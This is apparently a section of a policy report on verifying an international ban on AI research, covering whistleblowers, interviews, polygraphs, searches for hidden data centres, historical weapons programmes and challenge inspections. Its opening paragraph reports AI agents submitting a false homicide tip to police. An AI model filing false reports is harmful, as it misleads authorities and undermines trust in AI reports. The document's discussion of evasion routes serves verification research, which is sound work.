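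Inspectors might find reports from AI agents hard to trust. Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had submitted a false homicide tip in Philadelphia, one of several incidents collected in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If a million agents each filed one false report every thousand days, the authority would receive an average of a thousand false reports a day.

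### Interviews with researchers

Inspectors can also question people who have not volunteered anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff, and Scher proposes similar interviews with AI researchers and relevant officials. These interviews are partly meant to catch lies, because members of a secret project could agree on a story but would need to remember it under separate questioning.

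An inspector might ask two former colleagues how they spent the same week, which machines they used and who else was in the room, then compare the answers with travel and payroll records. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed scope to protect secrets. It would be better for the agreement to fix only the subjects, because liars could rehearse their answers if it fixed the exact wording.

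The draft treaty allows a researcher's own government to sit in on the interview. Someone from a secret state project can hardly confess in front of that government, so supervised interviews can't replace the private visits that Baker and colleagues propose.

Annual interviews would require a manageable number of staff. Seventy-five pairs of interviewers, each holding two interviews a day for 200 days a year, could question 30,000 researchers. Most researchers would have nothing to report, and a careful liar would probably get through a short interview, but everyone would have a regular chance to mention something odd.

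### Statements signed by employees

A cheaper measure is to require several employees to regularly sign a statement that their organisation is not doing or planning any forbidden research. Scher suggests at least five signatories from different divisions. The measure is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies to certify financial reports personally and sets criminal penalties for false certification.

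Having to sign should make people ask questions first, and they can't later claim that nobody asked them. But a company with something to hide would choose signatories who knew nothing. Even if inspectors chose five signatories at random from a company of 1,000 where 20 people knew about a forbidden project, the chance of including any of those 20 would be only about 10%. Inspectors would do better to pick the people who approve large jobs or maintain the training code. Scher thinks the measure would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

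### Polygraphs

A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while someone answers questions, on the theory that lying changes them. The CIA and the National Security Agency require the test for all their personnel. As Scher acknowledges, scientists have not established that it is reliable for screening.

The main review, a 2003 report by the US National Research Council, found that polygraphs can distinguish lies from truth at well above chance, though far from perfectly, when examiners ask about a specific incident and the subject has not trained to beat the test. Screening is harder because the questions are vague and few people are guilty. The Council imagined 10,000 employees who included 10 spies, and made a fairly generous assumption about the test's accuracy. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Making the test strict enough to flag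 only about 40 people in total would mean missing eight of the spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

If 30,000 AI researchers included the same proportion of violators, the more sensitive test would accuse about 4,800 innocent people and catch 24 guilty ones. It would make more sense to use a polygraph only after a specific report, when an examiner could ask whether someone had worked in a particular building. Even then, a failed test should only lead to more investigation.

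Scher would sponsor research into better lie detection. Baker and colleagues agree that it could make interviews more robust, but because it could be abused, they do not recommend developing it. A state could use a reliable lie detector to test everyone in its secret laboratory regularly and find out who had spoken to an inspector.

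## Searching for undeclared projects

An insider who reports a hidden project can usually say where it is. Without such a report, intelligence analysts have to work out who might be doing forbidden research, and where. Scher expects them to watch people and organisations they already consider risky, using intercepted messages, payments for chip rentals, signs of hiring, and conversations with people close to the researchers. They would also look for projects that nobody suspects yet, which is harder because they have to search a whole country.

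A search might begin with people, because few people can improve training methods. Suppose three specialists stop attending conferences in the same spring. Analysts find that all three have moved to one city and joined a new company there that claims to design drugs. Customs records show that the company imported servers with about 1,000 AI chips, and the local grid has a new, constant load of 1.3 megawatts.

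A real drug company might have bought the same servers, so the analysts need evidence that fits only one of the two explanations. A drug company would hire chemists and rent laboratory space. If an agent learns from the contractor who installed the cooling that the building has no laboratory, the analysts should become much more suspicious. If they find that the company has hired chemists, they should probably drop the case, though that is hard after a year's work.

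They also need sources that don't depend on each other. An invoice, a bank transfer and a customs form may agree because the same front company supplied the details for all three. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, spent two years testing whether public data could expose nuclear smuggling. According to its report *Signals in the Noise*, smugglers set up front companies, forge documents and launder money, and too often escape detection. But they still use ordinary banks and shipping, and leave traces there.

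### What each source could reveal

At 2025 prices, ten H100s cost about $300,000, a thousand cost $31 million and 100,000 cost $3.1 billion. The table gives a rough idea of what analysts could learn about a hidden project of each size.

| Source | 10 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agents | Little, unless they know one of a few people | Accounts from technicians, suppliers and former colleagues | Accounts from builders, officials and hundreds of staff |
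| Intercepted communications | Careless messages | Orders, hiring and fault reports | Dealings with ministries and power companies |
| Financial records | Spending that looks normal for a laboratory | Large payments, perhaps through a front company | A major item in a state or company budget |
| Chip sales | Almost nothing | A shipment that never reached its stated buyer | A gap in national totals |
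| Satellite images | Nothing | A building that looks like many others | Construction, cooling equipment and power lines |
| Open publications | A researcher who boasts or goes quiet | Job advertisements, several researchers who go quiet | Permits and local news as well |

Human agents are the most useful source for learning what a building is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could have such agents working in less than a year. Agents could also run stings by posing as recruiters for a secret project or as people with unregistered chips to rent. Scher and colleagues expect each country to run stings mainly at home, because foreign stings would raise sovereignty questions. Stings would therefore help catch rogue academics but would be of little use against a state.

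Intercepted communications are most useful for finding projects that have to deal with outsiders. Encryption hides a message's contents but often not its sender or recipient, so analysts might notice a cooling company exchanging daily messages with a ministry that has no known data centre. Five people working in one room and running an AI model on their own chips would leave analysts very little to intercept.

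Chip sales look like the best starting point for finding larger projects, because only a few companies make the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because developers can split one training run across several small sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments also use customs data to track other important components.

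Many chips are already missing from the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total compute. Many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China could declare under a treaty. If China left 1% of this smuggled compute undeclared, it would have 6,600 H100-equivalents for a hidden project, based on the median estimate.

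The draft treaty is inconsistent about how long it would take to find all the clusters it covers. Article V gives each country 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100s. The expected timeline in an appendix has the largest clusters under monitoring on the first day and those above 100 H100s by day 100, but allows two years for the rest.

Open publications would mostly expose people who aren't trying hard to hide. Scher thinks ideology might lead some researchers to keep publishing forbidden work or holding events. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already collects scientific literature to help check nuclear programmes, and a verification authority could do the same for AI. A careful project would publish nothing, but analysts can sometimes learn from the absence of publications too.

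### Researchers who go quiet

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by anything. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and nothing new on nuclear fission from the leading American physicists. He concluded that they were keeping their work secret because it had become military, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb.

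Flyorov was right about the Americans, who had been withholding papers on fission since 1940. Stalin also had warnings besides the letter. Soviet spies had already reported in 1941 on British plans for a bomb, as David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

The inference worked because a whole active field had stopped publishing. If a field normally produces 100 papers a year at random times, the chance of a year with none is e^−100, or practically zero. Silence from one person is much weaker evidence. A researcher who averages two papers a year has a chance of e^−2, about 14%, of publishing nothing in a given year. Among 30,000 such researchers, about 4,000 would publish nothing that year by chance.

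A research ban would also remove the contrast that Flyorov relied on. Everyone who obeyed the ban would stop publishing on the forbidden subject, so silence there would not be evidence of cheating. Analysts would have to look for people who had also disappeared from permitted work, with no talks, no papers in a neighbouring field and no known employer. The draft treaty's plan to monitor researchers' employment could help with this.

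Watching for researchers who drop out of sight would be more practical with a short list. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and say that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. They cite a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. If analysts followed 500 people and 4% dropped out of sight each year for ordinary reasons, they would have 20 cases a year to look into, compared with 1,200 if they followed 30,000 people.

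Several colleagues dropping out of sight together is more informative than one researcher doing so. Suppose those 30,000 researchers work in teams of eight, and each has a 1% chance of dropping out of sight in any quarter. The chance that at least three members of a given team do so in the same quarter is about 1 in 19,000. With 3,750 teams, this would happen by coincidence less than once a year. Colleagues also leave together for innocent reasons, such as starting a company, but analysts could check each case.

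A government that expected this could give its researchers a cover by having them keep their university posts, give occasional talks, and put their names on papers that other people wrote. By late 2026 an AI model could write much of such a paper, so this cover takes less work than it used to.

### How large a secret data centre could be

If analysts can't find the people working on an undeclared project, they can look for its data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as a data centre shrinks. A data centre's most recognisable feature from above is its cooling equipment. The table gives the paper's findings for undisguised data centres, with power draw rounded.

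| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very large plant | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Much lower |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Very low |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building would be unusual. A software classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four smaller ones. They warn that their detection threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence services may be able to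 do better. Scher and colleagues similarly think that intelligence services can probably locate centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They say it is unclear whether services could locate centres of 1,000, and that it may become quite difficult below 100.

Electricity records are less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. A steady load day and night distinguishes a data centre from most offices, but not from cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges or cold stores. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other businesses use that much power. Foreign analysts might also have to steal the records or put their own sensors on the grid.

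A state could disguise a much larger centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although one at the upper end would be hard to conceal. For a rough upper bound, they start from the 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide, of which public information links 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. They don't suggest that anyone has a million chips in one place.

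A power line for 130 megawatts would be visible from space, as would the work of burying one. A state might instead generate its own power, and *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce a comparable amount. The state could also put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. Inspectors could also compare each smelter's output with its electricity use, since making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours. A smelter that diverted 130 megawatts to chips would produce about 80,000 tonnes less per year than expected.

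Some people have suggested that undeclared data centers could be hidden on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that power and cooling for 100,000 H100-equivalents would be manageable there but repairs would not. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour, and a technician would often have to fix the problem by hand.

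Satellites and heat sensors would probably miss an underwater data centre once it was running. Listening devices might detect the hum of its transformers, but only from within about 5 to 20 kilometres. Its installation would be easier to notice, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues consider a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building a much easier option, partly because underwater equipment is hard to repair. That argument is weaker for research than for one large training run, since a broken chip would stop only one of many small experiments.

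A violator could also avoid large sites by spreading a training run over thousands of small clusters, each below the treaty's limit, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes. MIRI has since changed its definition of a monitored cluster to include any with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of such a run and requires five times as many sites. A frontier-scale run would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit every one.

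That seems a strong objection to distributed training, but it matters less for someone who only wants to do research. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could run ten separate experiments without any network between them, and someone could carry the results between sites on a memory stick.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, because they can run both experiments and the AI agents that design them. Based on the sizes above, a hidden centre with 1,000 H100s could run about a thousand experiments a month of the size that was enough for half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and analysts might not recognise it in satellite images. Until AI can do most of the research itself, analysts could also find such a centre through its experts.

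### Three weapons programmes

Intelligence services have searched for hidden weapons programmes before, with mixed results. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and the following year created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

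Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, the programme's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in the journal *Science* that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

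The 16-year delay is a concern for any plan that relies on insiders. If 10,000 people had known enough to expose the programme, one important defector in 16 years would mean that each had about a 1 in 160,000 chance of exposing it per year, far below the 1% in the earlier examples. Closed borders and the secret police explain some of the difference, and the convention had no inspectors to receive a report. But a secret AI project might have similar security and only a few dozen staff.

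After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret and hid the programme from the IAEA inspectors who visited to check the nuclear material it had declared. When the Gulf War started in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two Iraqi nuclear sites on its target list. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), inspectors later found more than 20.

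Inspectors uncovered Iraq's undeclared nuclear program in 1991 because Iraq had lost a war and had to let them in. An Iraqi engineer who defected told American officials about the uranium enrichment equipment. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, and in September they seized documents on the design of a bomb. Before the war, the IAEA had inspected what Iraq declared, which revealed little about work elsewhere. Auditing a known AI company would have the same limitation.

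American intelligence agencies made the opposite error in October 2002, when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied partly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological laboratories and later admitted making them up. They also thought that some aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, when Iraq wanted them for rockets. On 7 March 2003, two weeks before the United States and its allies invaded, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

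The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no significant stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements. Iraq's earlier deception had made it easy to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. Inspectors could misjudge AI chips as the agencies misjudged the tubes, because a cluster bought for weather forecasting looks the same as one bought for forbidden research.

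Iran's case is the closest to AI research because some of the suspected weapons work was done on computers. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The United States obtained documents on suspected weapons research in 2004 and passed information to the IAEA in 2005. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort towards a bomb until the end of 2003. It also found that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Section T of the 2015 nuclear deal banned that kind of modelling.

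Much of the inspectors' information came from other governments' intelligence services, and they had not found the models by searching computers. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages of records from the old programme. Iran had kept the records for more than 14 years after the main effort ended, which supports Scher's point that researchers tend to leave a paper trail, though someone still had to find the warehouse.

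Nuclear programmes also leave physical traces that AI research does not. In 2003 IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at Iranian sites and found microscopic particles of enriched uranium, some of which had arrived on imported equipment. A deleted training method leaves no such residue. Biological weapons can escape and kill people, as at Sverdlovsk, whereas a failed experiment on eight H100s only produces a bad model. However, very few factories make the best chips, and most of the leading AI researchers were working in public until recently. Both facts should help inspectors most when they are looking for a large project that began after monitoring did.

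Delay would also be more harmful. The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for 16 years and Iraq's for about ten. If a hidden laboratory doubled the efficiency of its methods each year, far below the sixfold annual rate before a ban, after five years it would need a thirty-second of the original computation for the same result. Analysts who found the laboratory at that point could close it, but they would also have to find every copy of what it had learned.

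### National technical means

A country can collect some evidence without entering another's territory, using methods such as satellites, signal interception, and other sensors that it operates itself. Arms-control treaties call these methods national technical means. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's national technical means or using deliberate concealment to impede them. Later nuclear treaties repeated these rules.

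Article X of the draft treaty copies this language. It would forbid a government from jamming a rival's satellite, for instance, or disguising a data centre as a warehouse. But the original rule was written for missile silos and submarines, which satellites can see. Most AI research happens indoors, where satellites can't see it, and ordinary encryption hides the messages about it, so negotiators would have to decide which kinds of concealment to prohibit. They could list specific acts, such as falsifying electricity records or disguising cooling equipment.

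The article protects only methods that are consistent with international law. Spies would still risk prison in the country they spied on.

### Warrants and challenge inspections

Inspectors usually need to get inside a suspected site to confirm a suspicion. Scher suggests international search warrants for buildings, files and computers. A purely domestic judge might protect a national project, while foreign inspectors with unlimited powers might look for trade secrets. Scher's compromise is an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. A warrant could suit a small case, such as a search of one researcher's flat, but the researcher might be tipped off if local police had to know about the search in advance.

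For larger sites, the main precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host can cover sensitive equipment, negotiate over access, and keep inspectors out of the disputed area for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

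No member has ever used this right, though several have accused others of breaking the convention. Governments have not given one agreed reason, but some are easy to guess:

- The accuser may have to reveal evidence that endangers a spy or shows what its satellites can see.
- If inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim that they have cleared it, even if it moved the evidence first.
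- The accused can respond by demanding an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's country.
- Private talks and other kinds of investigation carry less risk.

The longer the right goes unused, the more serious the first request will seem. The unused right may still deter some violations, but nobody knows how many.

Inspectors may have evidence of an undeclared site and still be unable to visit it. In February 1993 the IAEA used American satellite images to support its demand for a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had no way to force North Korea to admit its inspectors.

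The draft treaty would require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect it, which is faster than the chemical convention requires. In the meantime, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That should be enough to stop anyone from removing 1,000 H100s, which would weigh about 16 tonnes in their servers. But a single server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and could be removed before the decision was made, and the contents of a researcher's notebook could be carried out on a chip the size of a fingernail.

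The procedure for approving an inspection is a bigger weakness. The draft requires consensus in its Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would work better, as long as the council had enough members and the accused government could not vote.

The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on each country's territory. If inspectors chose sites at random from 3,000 plausible buildings, 20 visits would have less than a 1% chance of including the right one, so inspectors would still need intelligence to choose sites. But the two governments could agree to use all 20 inspections every year, whether or not they suspected anything. A visit based on a spy's report would then look like any other, and requesting one would no longer amount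 to an accusation.

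## Judging the combined evidence

Inspectors will seldom find direct proof of a forbidden training method. They are more likely to have indirect signs, such as an odd power reading, a team that has stopped publishing and a model that scores a few points higher than expected, and will have to decide whether together these amount to a violation. Some of the signs will have innocent explanations. Carnegie Endowment (2011), discussing how to verify the abolition of nuclear weapons, expected discrepancies even in states that complied faithfully, and proposed challenge inspections to investigate them.

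### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the verification authority monitors 1,000 laboratories and 2% of them are breaking the ban. The authority runs a check that flags 80% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of honest laboratories. The check will flag 16 of the 20 violators and 49 of the 980 honest laboratories. A flagged laboratory therefore has a 16 in 65 chance of being a violator, or about 25%.

The authority then runs a second, equally accurate check on those 65 laboratories. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the second will flag about 13 of the 16 violators and two or three of the 49 honest laboratories. A laboratory that fails both checks has about an 84% chance of being a violator.

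The calculation is quicker with odds. A 2% chance means odds of 1 to 49. Each alarm multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16, so they become 16 to 49 after one alarm and 256 to 49 after two. A clear result multiplies them by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. If one check raises an alarm and the other doesn't, the chance of a violation is about 6%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody can measure. The table repeats the calculation for a trusting government and a suspicious one.

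| Chance before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 34% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |

Two governments could look at the same two alarms and reasonably disagree about whether a laboratory had probably cheated.

### Alarms that share a cause

Suppose an engineer replaces a laboratory's power meter and the new one reads too high. The faulty readings trigger two alarms. The inspectors' software reports that the chips are doing more work than the company declared, and a different program, which classifies jobs by their power draw, flags some of them as possible training.

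If the second check repeated every mistake of the first, its alarm would leave the chance of a violation at 25%. If it repeated half of them, it would wrongly flag about 25 of the 49 honest laboratories, and the chance would rise only to 34%. The inspectors would learn more from evidence that doesn't depend on the meter, such as the code or an engineer's account of the job.

If the authority acts when either of two independent checks raises an alarm, it will detect 96% of violators but trouble nearly 10% of honest laboratories. If it waits for both, it will detect only 64% of violators but trouble one honest laboratory in 400. It could reasonably ask questions after one alarm and send inspectors after two.

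Unrelated events can also seem to confirm each other. On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded a small tremor from beneath the Kara Sea, 130 kilometres from Russia's nuclear test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (R. Jeffrey Smith, 1997) describes how, two days later, a CIA alert reported that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon, and the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain. The US government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997).

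Russia had been conducting weapons-related experiments at the site that month, but an expert panel concluded that they almost certainly had nothing to do with the tremor. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, thought that the monitoring instruments had worked very well but that the American agencies could have done better. Sykes (1997), in *Anatomy of a False Alarm*, warned that more sensitive instruments also pick up more small earthquakes, some of which analysts will mistake for tests. Sensitive chip monitors would likewise pick up more legitimate jobs that look odd. As a precaution, analysts could judge each signal before they hear about the others.

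### From suspicion to a finding

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches a procedure for a treaty on large training runs. A joint secretariat would compare companies' records with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat would ask for managed access, a visit in which the host can protect unrelated secrets. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow.

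The authority enforcing a research ban could match each step to the strength of the evidence. A 25% chance of a violation would justify ordering the laboratory to preserve its logs and explain the discrepancy, which would take an honest laboratory little effort. An 84% chance would justify an inspection but probably not an accusation, because two or three of the roughly 15 laboratories that failed both checks would be honest. Before telling a government that its rival had cheated, the authority should be able to name a particular act. For example, it might have found code containing a method that isn't in the register, then repeated a segment of training and confirmed that the laboratory ran that code.

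A refusal to admit inspectors is also evidence of a violation, though weaker than it looks. Even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country could in practice refuse a challenge inspection, according to NDU Press (2018). Suppose 90% of violators would refuse, and 30% of honest governments would also refuse because they had military secrets at the site. A refusal would then triple the odds of a violation, raising a 25% probability to about 50%.

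The authority can't wait for certainty. Daley points out that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model gives no warning. A training method can spread even earlier, before anyone has used it in a large model.

### How much hidden research a halt can bear

Some research will escape every check, so the treaty's members need to know how much of it they can tolerate. A simple model gives a rough idea, though it is an illustration and not a forecast. It takes the central estimate that efficiency rose sixfold a year before the ban, and assumes that effort then falls to 5% of its former level, within Scher's informal range of 1% to 10%. After *T* years, the total gain is

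6^(T × s)

where *s* is the speed of progress compared with its speed before the ban.

If progress is proportional to effort, *s* is 0.05, and ten years of hidden research would achieve as much as half a year did before, a gain of about 2.5-fold. If progress is proportional to the square root of effort, *s* is about 0.22, and ten years would bring a gain of about 55-fold.

Progress might scale with roughly the square root of research effort. In a crowded field many people try the same ideas, so losing 95% of them reduces progress by less than 95%, and those who remain can start with the most promising ideas. But researchers in hiding can't share results freely and have few chips for larger tests, and the most capable people may have left, so progress could fall even faster than effort.

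A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take sixteen H100s five years. The same chips could match its results in two years after a 2.5-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, and in about a month after a 55-fold gain. In the table, only one assumption changes at a time.

| Hidden research | Gain if proportional to effort | Gain if it follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 5% effort for ten years | 2.5-fold | 55-fold |
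| 1% effort for ten years | 1.2-fold | 6-fold |
| 10% effort for ten years | 6-fold | 290-fold |
| 5% effort, stopped after three years | 1.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 5% effort for ten years, with AI agents quadrupling it | 36-fold | 3,000-fold |

Early detection helps a great deal, as long as no other group gets hold of what the researchers learned.

The last row uses OpenAI's three-to-one ratio of agent to human work in August 2026, and generously counts a day of agent work as equal to a day of human work. But it assumes that agents get no better for ten years, which seems very unlikely.

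The model also assumes that everyone shares their discoveries. If ten groups split the 5% effort equally and never communicated, each would gain only 1.1-fold or 3.5-fold in ten years. Preventing violators from publishing or meeting could therefore matter almost as much as finding them. The result also depends on the estimate of sixfold progress before the ban. If that progress were threefold, the first row would be 1.7-fold and 12-fold.

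Whether a halt stays safe despite these gains depends on its safety margin, which is how much more efficient methods must become before a violator could build something dangerous with the chips available to it. With 5% effort and no help from agents, a 100-fold margin would last 51 years if progress were proportional to effort, and about 11 years if it were proportional to the square root of effort. If agents quadrupled the effort, the margin would last 13 years or less than six, respectively. Nobody knows the real margin, which is a good reason for a treaty to start with a large one.

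### The 28 mechanisms together

Scher's catalogue divides its 28 mechanisms by target and ranks them within each group, based on an informal assessment of their costs and benefits.

| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Known laboratories | 12 | Code review by AI | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
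| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Allowing only approved models |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping today's algorithms and data secret |

For hidden projects, intelligence on known suspects ranks second and the search for unknown ones ranks third, ahead of interviews and search warrants. For known laboratories, resident auditors and employee-monitoring software rank after code review. Tests for unexplained gains in capability rank second to last. Scher notes that researchers can't yet predict well how compute and data affect a model's abilities, and that models increasingly recognise tests, so a surprising score can only justify further investigation.

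The last group aims to prevent violations rather than detect them. If companies protected their strongest models and unpublished methods, a hidden project would have to start from public knowledge, perhaps several months behind the frontier. This would set the project back at the start but give no continuing assurance. Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state, and notes that important methods are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

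Governments could introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements without much preparation. Several other methods need significant research first, especially those that verify what chips are doing. The methods that are ready depend mostly on human witnesses, so a government that waited until AI did most of the research would need the unfinished methods more.

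The 28 mechanisms also amount to far fewer than 28 independent checks. All five checks on declared chips would miss an undeclared cluster, and several checks on known laboratories rely on the same company logs. For most of the mechanisms, nobody has measured how often they would catch a violator or accuse an honest laboratory, so the authority couldn't yet replace the 80% and 5% in the example with real figures. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

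### Three inspections or seven

Even with good figures, governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty would have needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven.

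In February William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, expected 40 to 50 suspicious events a year in the Soviet Union. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), he thought other intelligence might explain half of them. His staff believed the Soviets could probably get away with one or a few secret tests, but not a meaningful series.

Suppose 25 events remained unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 12% chance of including it and seven would have a 28% chance. If five were tests, the chance of including at least one would be 50% with three inspections and 84% with seven. A president would still have to judge whether a 50% risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev, and how much harm one undetected test would do.

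American officials disagreed about whether the Soviets could test nuclear weapons in secret despite inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) describes a meeting at which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought that six to ten inspections would rule out a significant test. John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought that the Soviets could carry out a useful series of tests without being caught.

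McNamara had pointed out that instruments must detect the explosion, analysts must distinguish it from other events, and inspectors must search the right area and find evidence there. The overall chance of finding a violation is the product of these four probabilities. A Pentagon official who started from this list concluded that six to eight inspections a year were satisfactory. Colonel W. Y. Smith, in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, used that official's data and found only a 1 in 100 chance of discovering a violation with five inspections, or 3 in 100 with six and more generous assumptions. Smith would have preferred an unpoliced moratorium, with the United States ready to resume testing, to a badly inspected ban that made Americans complacent.

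The search for a hidden AI laboratory involves a similar chain. Suppose analysts have a 50% chance of noticing signs of it and a 40% chance of then telling it apart from innocent sites. Inspectors then have an 80% chance of arriving before the evidence is gone and a 50% chance of recognising the research. The overall chance of detection is 8%. With a detection rate that low and a false-alarm rate still at 5%, a search that found nothing would lower the estimated probability of a hidden laboratory only from 2% to 1.9%.

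According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Americans held that promises to disarm are empty without control, while the Soviets held that verification without disarmament amounts to espionage. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16* records a Soviet negotiator arguing that the Americans' willingness to halve their earlier inspection quota proved it had never had any foundation. This was a debating point, but a reasonable one. Daley considers both sides' numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

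Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, told Kennedy that nearly three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. A compromise of three inspections anywhere and two more in the Kuriles alone would deter cheating about as well as five anywhere, because a tremor outside those areas would have been more conspicuous. AI negotiators can't use geography this way, because a small cluster is unremarkable in almost any city.

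In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections altogether, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* recounts. The treaty signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground testing legal. Governments that couldn't agree on how to inspect small AI experiments might similarly ban only large training runs.

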